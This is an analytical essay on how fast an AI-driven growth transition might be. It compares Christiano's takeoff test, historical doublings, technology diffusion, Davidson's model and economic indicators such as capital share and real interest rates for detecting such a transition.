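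Bets make people put a number on their beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports a bet between Moll and MacAskill with stakes that break even at a 20 percent chance of fast growth. The size of a bet matters relative to the bettor's other interests. An employee with $5 million in AI shares who stakes $25,000 on fast growth may still gain more from spreading enthusiasm than they would lose on the bet. If the same employee bets on slow growth, they may only be insuring against a fall in their shares. Someone who forecasts 30 percent growth but will bet only on a single year of 10 percent is either very cautious with money or less sure of the forecast than they appear.

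People who make dated predictions risk less than people who bet, but they build up a record that others can score. In a 2025 podcast about the next 15 years of AI, the Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman described a most likely scenario in which AI would do the bulk of the work on a famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. That happened in 2026, when AI solved the problem about fluid flow. They also projected growth of 10 percent a year by 2035, and joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI people insanely low. Their correct prediction about mathematics is a good reason to listen to them about capabilities, but it is weaker support for the growth forecast, which depends on much more than what AI can do.

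A dated prediction is useful only if people can tell whether the event has happened. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly publishes revised forecasts, which makes it hard for the group to forget earlier ones. But its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when AI will reach the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Outsiders could argue for years about what a company would rather do, so a prediction about its payroll would be easier to check.

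A speaker's motives matter least when other people can check the evidence. OpenAI gains a great deal from solving a Millennium Prize problem, but mathematicians don't need to trust the company, because a computer can check every step of the proof. Nobody can check a forecast of growth in 2035 that way, but a forecaster can publish the calculation behind it. Anthropic did this with its scenarios, and within 48 hours 23,075 people from 146 countries had entered their own answers to see what growth the model would give.

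## Estimating how fast a transition would be

Industrialisation took between 50 and 250 years in Britain, depending on what historians measure and when they start counting. Estimates for a transition driven by AI range from minutes to decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what will happen and partly because they define speed differently.

### Calendar time and Christiano's test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries (described in AI Impacts, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). Industrialisation was slow on this scale, and farming, which took millennia to spread, was slower still. Using the scale requires agreement on when a takeoff starts and ends, which forecasters don't have.

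Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether a takeoff is slow that uses only figures for world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The same rule applies to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 100 percent for doubling in one year.

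The table shows two invented paths, each starting with output of 100.

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output | Sudden path: growth | Sudden path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 147 | 4% | 114 |
| 5 | 30% | 191 | 6% | 120 |
| 6 | 45% | 277 | 10% | 133 |
| 7 | 70% | 470 | 20% | 159 |
| 8 | 100% | 940 | 100% | 318 |

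On the gradual path, output grows 2.5-fold from the start of year 3 to the end of year 6. This completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins in year 8, so the transition counts as slow. On the sudden path, output grows by only 46 percent in the four years before year 8, so the transition counts as fast. The one-year doubling comes in the same year on both paths, but they are classified differently because the test depends on how gradually growth accelerates, not on the date. Even the sudden path gives some warning, since world growth of 20 percent in year 7 would already be far above any on record.

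The smooth acceleration that economists have fitted to history passes this test easily. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, so each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore takes 2^B years, which is four years or less if B is 2 or less. Roodman's estimate of B, 0.55, gives about a year and a half, and Kremer's rule, where B is 1, gives two years. Growth would fail the test only if it accelerated much more sharply than in either model.

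AI could cause an acceleration that sharp if it replaced workers and improved quickly enough. Suppose total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and people's output grows 3 percent a year. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from roughly matching people to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI grew from almost nothing to matching people, so total output had already doubled. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people. Total output has then grown by only about a quarter in four years, so the one-year doubling comes before a four-year doubling is complete. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year.

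Christiano writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement about takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. Kokotajlo's objection to GDP applies here too, since people could lose control of events before output had doubled in any short period, and the test would then not produce a result in time.

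### Earlier doublings of world output

AI Impacts checked whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff had happened before. It used Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which came from DeLong's series. For each date, it calculated how many years (n) output had taken to double, then looked for any earlier doubling that had taken 4n years or less.

In two periods, output appears to have doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The records before 10,000 BC are too sparse to be sure, but at the growth rate recorded just before that date, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

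Industrialisation was not such a case. World output had already doubled in the 300 years after 1300, so any later doubling that took 75 years or more had a close enough precedent. By the time output was doubling faster than that, it had gone through other doublings of intermediate length. The doubling after 1300 was nearly such a case, because output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery, and output had doubled in the 1,200 years to 1200.

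The case between 4000 and 3000 BC depends on the population in 4000 BC, which is very uncertain. The usual estimates are that population grew from 7 million to 14 million in that millennium. If 10 million people were alive in 4000 BC, population would have grown by only 40 percent over the next thousand years, after more than doubling in the previous six thousand, and the period would no longer count as a case.

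The earlier case has a different weakness. When estimates are thousands of years apart, a population could collapse and then double within a few centuries without the series showing it. If that happened even once in the Stone Age, the recovery would count as an earlier doubling, and the case would no longer hold.

Both cases belong to the same transition, the move to farming. World output may therefore have failed Christiano's test once, during a change that took thousands of years, but it passed during the move to industry, the only transition with reasonable figures. Hanson's fitted curves also show a sharper switch to farming than to industry, relative to the growth rates of the time, but he used DeLong's series too, so the agreement adds little. The study is fair evidence against the claim that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented, but it can't provide a base rate.

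### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in blog posts about whether earlier transitions are any guide to AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. The two men disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

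Hanson treated AI as a possible next growth mode in his series. His June 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, predicted that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. He did not expect one party to capture the gains, because the advantage of going first seemed to have shrunk with each transition. Our form of life apparently eliminated all its rivals, whereas Britain started the industrial revolution without gaining much on the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe did gain a good deal on everyone else.

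He suggested several reasons for this. People have become better at copying each other's ideas, and it is harder to displace a trading partner than an isolated competitor. Also, if a lead lasts a fixed share of a doubling time, it now spans fewer generations. On Hanson's figures, output doubled every 909 years under farming, or about 36 human generations, while today it doubles in about one. This last reason may not apply to AI, because developers can copy or replace an AI system in much less than a human generation. A commenter on the post also doubted that AI would be easy to copy. Rivals can take apart a machine to learn how it works, but they can't easily do that with software that never leaves its owner's server.

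Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Although the team understood better than almost anyone where computing was going, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few big insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

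Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a good guide only when the new case has similar causes. They help predict how the next building project will go, but nobody could have predicted the first molecule that copied itself, or the life that followed, by extending the earlier history of stars and planets. He argued that a mind that improves itself would be new in the same way. People have improved their tools, knowledge and research methods using brains that have stayed much the same, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the improving.

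Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between steady and self-reinforcing growth with a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes it at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected self-improvement to fizzle out if the AI was too weak to make useful changes, and otherwise to explode. Growth models of the research feedback loop have a similar threshold.

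Hanson tested this theory against history. If changes in how people think matter most, then writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that the key to industry was a network of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

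Hanson explains farming and industry better than Yudkowsky does, but Yudkowsky's claim about AI does not depend on how he explains them. If an AI could redesign itself without human help, the way gains spread in earlier transitions would be weak evidence about what happens next. However, Yudkowsky's argument implies only that progress would speed up, not by how much. He said his view supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that progress should speed up if engineers could think a million times faster. Even a large speedup could take years to reach the rest of the economy.

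How fast growth rises and how many people benefit from it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse when recalling this debate. Hanson expected a very fast transition in which many parties would share. An economy that went from doubling every 23 years to doubling every month, within a few years, would probably fail Christiano's test for a slow transition. Yet *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual transition like the agricultural or industrial revolutions. The shrinking advantage of first movers is evidence only about who benefits.

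### How long technologies take to spread

A technology can't change world output until people in many countries use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimates that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use grows quickly after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep indicates a recent arrival. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the paper, uses this method to date the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It also finds that the lag between invention and adoption has shortened steadily for two centuries. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for every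 ten years later a technology was invented.

That trend cannot continue indefinitely. Personal computers, invented in 1973, took about 14 years to reach the average country. If the lag kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade from there, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006 and be negative for later ones.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the estimates to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

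| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies have spread much faster than older ones, but solar power and electric cars have not. Equipment that people have to manufacture and install still takes decades to spread, which matters for AI to the extent that AI needs power stations, data centres and robots. The two-year figure for 4G also overstates how fast it spread. It counts everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. And because the data end in 2023, the average can't yet include a country that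 takes twenty years to get 4G.

These averages give Nigeria the same weight as the United States. Growth in world output depends mostly on a few large economies, which tend to adopt early, so 41 years is too long as a guide to a growth transition. However, the averages measure only when a technology arrives, and widespread use takes longer. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use the technologies they adopt about half as intensively as rich ones. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them.

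ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which suggests that AI has almost eliminated the first kind of delay. The economist Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to affect the economy sooner than steam or electricity did, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies in a later post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means "general-purpose technology"), that a technology needs much more than being easy to get and use to create economic value. Firms had to reorganise before they gained much from steam, electricity or personal computers, and he expects AI to need decades for the same reason. He is forecasting the effects of AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology, so this does not contradict his 2008 forecast about the next growth mode.

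### Slow transitions, each faster than the last

*Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) argues from history that a transition would take decades. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Someone who predicted then that engines would replace horses would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Early engines produced only up-and-down motion, burned enormous amounts of coal and were too heavy to move around. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses had to carry goods from the station to the door. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and tractors spread only after engineers had developed the internal combustion engine.

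The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines their argument, says that before ChatGPT most people would have called that pace fast.

A common argument for a fast transition is that each one has been quicker than the last, and *Big tech transitions are slow* accepts this. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so its guess for AI is decades. The guess is reasonable, but it extrapolates from a single ratio. If farming took 4,000 to 7,000 years and industry took 250, industry was 16 to 28 times faster. The same speed-up again would make the next transition take 9 to 16 years. If industry took 50 years, as Clark's productivity figures suggest, the same method gives roughly four to eight months. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the next transition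 could well be faster than industrialisation.

### Davidson's model and later ones

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the speed from the inputs to AI development instead. It starts the clock when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks people are paid for, and stops it when AI could do all of them. The time in between is

years of takeoff = how much more effective computing power the harder tasks need ÷ how fast that power grows.

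Effective computing power combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power to do all tasks as it needs to do a fifth of them. If developers increase effective computing power tenfold a year, the takeoff, from a fifth of tasks to all of them, lasts four years. If AI speeds up chip design and software research once it can do half of all tasks, and the second half of the gap therefore takes one year instead of two, the takeoff lasts three years. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance of a takeoff under one year, 50 percent under three and 80 percent under ten.

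The model's weakest input is how much more computing power the hardest tasks need, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that abilities improve fairly steadily with computing power, which someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would deny. It covers only how fast capabilities take off, so the economy could take many years longer to change.

The newer model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also covers output, which becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research and a small share of other work. Most people would call such a takeoff extremely fast, but Bostrom would call it moderate, and it could still count as slow by Christiano's test. If growth accelerated according to Kremer's rule and output became infinite after six years, the first doubling would take three years, the second a year and a half, and the third nine months, so the three-year doubling would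 be complete before the first one-year doubling began.

The main reason to expect a quicker change than adoption lags suggest is that in the past people did all the reorganising, such as redesigning factories, training workers and writing new procedures. AI that could do nearly all work could do much of this too, though not instantly, because builders would still need materials and sites, and legislators and customers could still take as long as they liked. If AI does cause a growth transition, a sensible central range is one to three decades from the first clear rise in world growth to a tenfold rate. That is several times faster than industrialisation by most measures, but gradual enough to pass Christiano's test. There is still a substantial chance, perhaps one in five, that the change would take less than ten years.

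## Checking the verdict against economic data

If an AI transition takes one to three decades, forecasters will have time to check their verdict while it happens. Output is the most direct measure, but other figures might change first, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital or the interest rate on government bonds.

### Nordhaus's six signs

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics would look like if growth were about to accelerate sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he uses "singularity" to mean a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He wrote in the paper's 2015 version that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs.

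Suppose the price of computing halves. If businesses can easily use computers in place of workers, they might buy four times as much computing, doubling their spending on it relative to everything else. If computers are useful only alongside workers, businesses might buy 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls by about 30 percent. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When it is above 1, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate spending and raises total growth; when it is below 1, that part's share of spending shrinks, as farming's did.

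| Sign | Why it would precede or accompany an explosion |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Otherwise scarce workers hold growth back |
| Productivity growth rises | This is the acceleration itself |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do work that people used to be paid for |
| Capital grows faster than output | Businesses buy more and more machines as they get cheaper |
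| Computers and software make up more of all capital | The growth would come from this kind of capital |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | The acceleration might be in goods that statisticians measure badly |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes a monthly set of indicators for the United States similar to Nordhaus's. It kept his signs about productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and dropped the other three. Nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, or regular estimates of productivity growth that the official accounts miss.

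The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital in 2030 is 56 percent above its level without AI and output is 32 percent above, so the ratio rises. But for an economy with ordinary saving to grow 30 percent a year, each unit of capital has to produce about four times as much as it does now, so the ratio would eventually have to fall.

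With several new measures added, there are twelve indicators. The lab assesses each one in three steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how large the swings around the trend are and how long they last.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has only fluctuated around its 2010 level.
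3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A value in the top 5 percent is strong evidence of transformation, the next 15 percent is mild evidence, and the bottom 20 percent is contradictory evidence. Everything else is neutral.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
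| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of total factor productivity; growth of output per hour; capital's share of electronics, counted through the supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth of energy use |
| Contradictory | None |

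The supply-chain measures give the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, including at the suppliers and their suppliers. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making more machines without paid human work. In electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling.

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, and the table supports that. Six of the twelve indicators give mild or strong evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20 percent chance of giving such evidence. The probability of six or more giving it would then be about 2 percent if the indicators moved independently. They do not move independently, since three of the six measure how much business capital consists of software, research or computing equipment.

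Both strong readings also continue rises that began long before generative AI. They count as evidence because the lab's comparison assumes those rises stopped in 2010. A change of direction since 2022 would be much stronger evidence than the continuation of an old trend. All three measures of growth are neutral.

Indicators based on shares can also understate a technology's importance. Coyle (2026) points out in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that transformative technologies become cheap, so people spend little on them. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British output, and printing 0.5 percent. AI's share could fall in the same way while people came to depend on it completely. By Nordhaus's reasoning,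 though, AI would then be like electricity, which changed a great deal without causing explosive growth.

### What interest rates should do

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, real rates would be much higher. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also stop saving, so high rates could result from either expectation.

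The later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, gives the simplest version of the rule:

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and σ (a different quantity from Nordhaus's elasticity) measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, expected growth of 1 percent gives a rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If σ is 2, the top of the usual range, growth of 30 percent still gives a rate of 16 percent.

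Some evidence supports the rule. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and found that higher rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. Real rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023, so the researchers concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly mistaken.

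Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against a moderate chance. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that yearly growth will immediately jump to 30 percent, and otherwise expect 1 percent. After ten years of 30 percent growth they would be 14 times as rich, and a bond payment would hardly matter to them. That possibility makes a ten-year bond worth almost 10 percent less to them today, which raises its yearly interest rate by only about one percentage point, from 2 to 3 percent. On a thirty-year bond the rise is about a third of a point, which investors could easily attribute to something else.

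*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* makes a different objection, that investors who expect transformative AI have little reason to bet on it. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect what investors know, because an investor who spots a mistaken price can profit by betting against it. But by the time a bet on transformative AI paid off, the investor would be either dead or so rich that the money hardly mattered. Someone who expects that future would spend more now instead, and one person's extra spending doesn't move interest rates.

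Interest rates have also fallen after AI news, although expectations of faster growth should raise them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

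In the simplest model, this means that each release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, seem slightly less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations compatible with faster expected growth. AI might enrich people who own shares at the expense of those who buy safe bonds, or enrich people who save most of what they earn. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but cast doubt on inferring expected growth directly from bond yields.

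A rise in rates would also be ambiguous. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years. Borrowing on that scale could push rates up even if the data centres turned out to be a poor investment. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating how AI will affect interest rates.

That spending is a sign of what some people expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term for the latest AI investments just to break even. This is a much more optimistic signal than bond yields. However, it reflects the beliefs of companies that build AI, and investors in British railways in the 1840s also put large sums into what they believed in and lost much of the money.

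### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Economists' forecasts differ too much to serve as a single standard for checking the data. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 of them in a table, including some already discussed and others from Goldman Sachs, the IMF, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Assumptions behind it |
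|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cuts their labour costs by 27% |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 | Almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's, but the gain arrives in five years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and most firms adopt it |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Intellectual work becomes 30% more productive, and faster innovation adds a lasting point |
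| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Investment in computing rises about 50-fold, and AI does most tasks within two decades |

The low figures are mostly for productivity, while the last two are total growth rates, so the extra growth in those two is a few points less. The 14 forecasts are not all independent. Several use Acemoglu's formula, and one from the Bank for International Settlements takes its main input from the Goldman Sachs and Baily forecasts.

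Most of the spread comes from how much work the forecasters assume AI will do. Those who predict the least growth assume it will affect a small, fixed set of tasks, while those who predict the most assume it will eventually do nearly everything and that the extra output will be invested in more machines. Epoch AI's model also assumes that society invests whatever would be best in the long run, about $25 trillion in its estimate for 2025. That is more than three times what Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend over five years. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't personally predict growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

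When researchers ask people directly for a forecast, the answers are much closer together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth for the United States in each of five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run.

### Three scenarios and their inputs

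Korinek and colleagues published their model and its three scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Peter McCrory, one of the economists involved, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The scenarios are useful for checking a verdict mainly because they tie each outcome to measurable inputs.

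| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use that replaces a worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
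| Output, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model leaves out robots, recessions and most of the feedback from AI to research, so it could be wrong in either direction. It also leaves out the link between growth and interest rates that Chow and colleagues rely on. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent.

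Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, and current data rule out none of them. Output figures for 2027 will therefore do little to distinguish them, but AI's share of work, in the third row of the table, could help sooner. In the extreme scenario, that share rises from 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years, doubling about every nine or ten months. It doubles about every 14 months in the substantial scenario and every 28 in the modest one. At those rates, the share in mid-2027 would be 3.4 percent on the extreme path and 1.9 percent on the modest one. The 1.4 percent is a rough estimate, based partly on how people use one company's AI, so anyone making this comparison would need to measure both years in the same way.

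### Why output has not moved yet

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including one about fluid flow. Yet American output and productivity are growing at about their usual rates.

The main reason is that AI still does little of the economy's work. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on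 jobs and productivity have been small so far.

If people use AI for 1.4 percent of all work and it makes that work 35 percent more productive, output is about half a percent higher. That adds an average of 0.14 percentage points to annual growth over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026. This is too small to detect in growth figures that vary by a percentage point or more from year to year.

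AI's most impressive results are also in activities that make up little of the economy. A proof about fluid flow adds almost nothing to output unless engineers find a use for it. About 38 percent of American workers are in jobs such as building, cooking and driving, which Korinek and colleagues treat as beyond AI's direct reach until 2030. Firms may need years to reorganise before they gain much from AI, as they did with electric motors.

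These explanations will become less convincing if AI's share of work rises to 10 or 15 percent and productivity growth still doesn't change.

### Britain in 1790

Industrialisation is the only transition with good enough records to try these tests on. By most accounts it was under way in 1790, but nearly all of the tests would have failed to detect it then.

Growth of output per person had risen only from 0.31 to 0.35 percent a year. Growth of total output had risen more, from 0.69 to 1.32 percent, but harvests varied so much that a one-year average would have hidden the increase. If yearly growth had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an increase of 0.63 points would put a typical year at about the 55th percentile of the old range, which is neutral under Stanford's method. Even at the peak of British growth, 2.3 percent a year, a typical year would have reached only the 63rd percentile.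 A twenty-year average would have produced mild evidence by the time of that peak, half a century or more after 1790.

Interest rates would have been no better a guide. By the rule of Chow and colleagues, investors who correctly foresaw growth of 0.35 percent instead of 0.31 percent would have raised the real rate by 0.04 percentage points. Estimated real rates rose sharply soon afterwards, during the Napoleonic wars, but Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders feared governments would default. Someone using the test at the time could have mistaken this wartime rise for a sign of an industrial revolution.

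A measure of new machinery would also have shown little, since steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of British capital as late as 1830. Energy use might have given some evidence, because people were burning more and more coal.

The best sign was that wages held steady while the population grew quickly. Wages should have fallen under the old relationship between the two, so anyone who knew that relationship could have seen that land was no longer limiting the economy as it had. Stanford's method could not have detected this, because it relies on figures that change. Detecting it required measuring the input that had been holding back growth. For AI, that means measuring how much the economy still depends on labour.

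The tests should work better now, because modern growth is steadier. If American growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of about 5.3 percent growth would be strong evidence. Growth would pass that level well before 2030 in the extreme scenario, but would only just reach it in 2030 in the substantial one. A transition as slow as Britain's would still go unnoticed for decades.

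### Missed signals and false alarms

If AI were beginning to transform economic growth, the early data would probably look much like today's. AI's share of work would be doubling every nine or ten months from a low base, while growth, productivity and unemployment stayed within their usual ranges. Neutral readings in 2027 would therefore not prove that nothing was happening, because the extreme and modest scenarios predict nearly the same readings for that year. If the readings were still neutral by 2029, they would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario.

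The boom in data-centre construction could cause a false alarm. Building data centres raises investment, electricity use, borrowing and computing's share of capital, whether or not the AI proves useful. Several of Stanford's indicators could therefore rise together during the boom and fall together if it ended.

Measured productivity can also rise without a new technology causing it. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $50. The average is $95. If the ten leave, the average rises to $100, a gain of about 5 percent, although nobody has become more productive. The Economist suggests that something like this has been happening in the United States, where tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

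A real acceleration caused by a new technology can still be temporary. American output grew 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of the internet boom, and computers accounted for much of the rise in productivity growth. The evidence of a growth transition was better that year than it is for AI today, but within a decade productivity was growing more slowly than before the boom.
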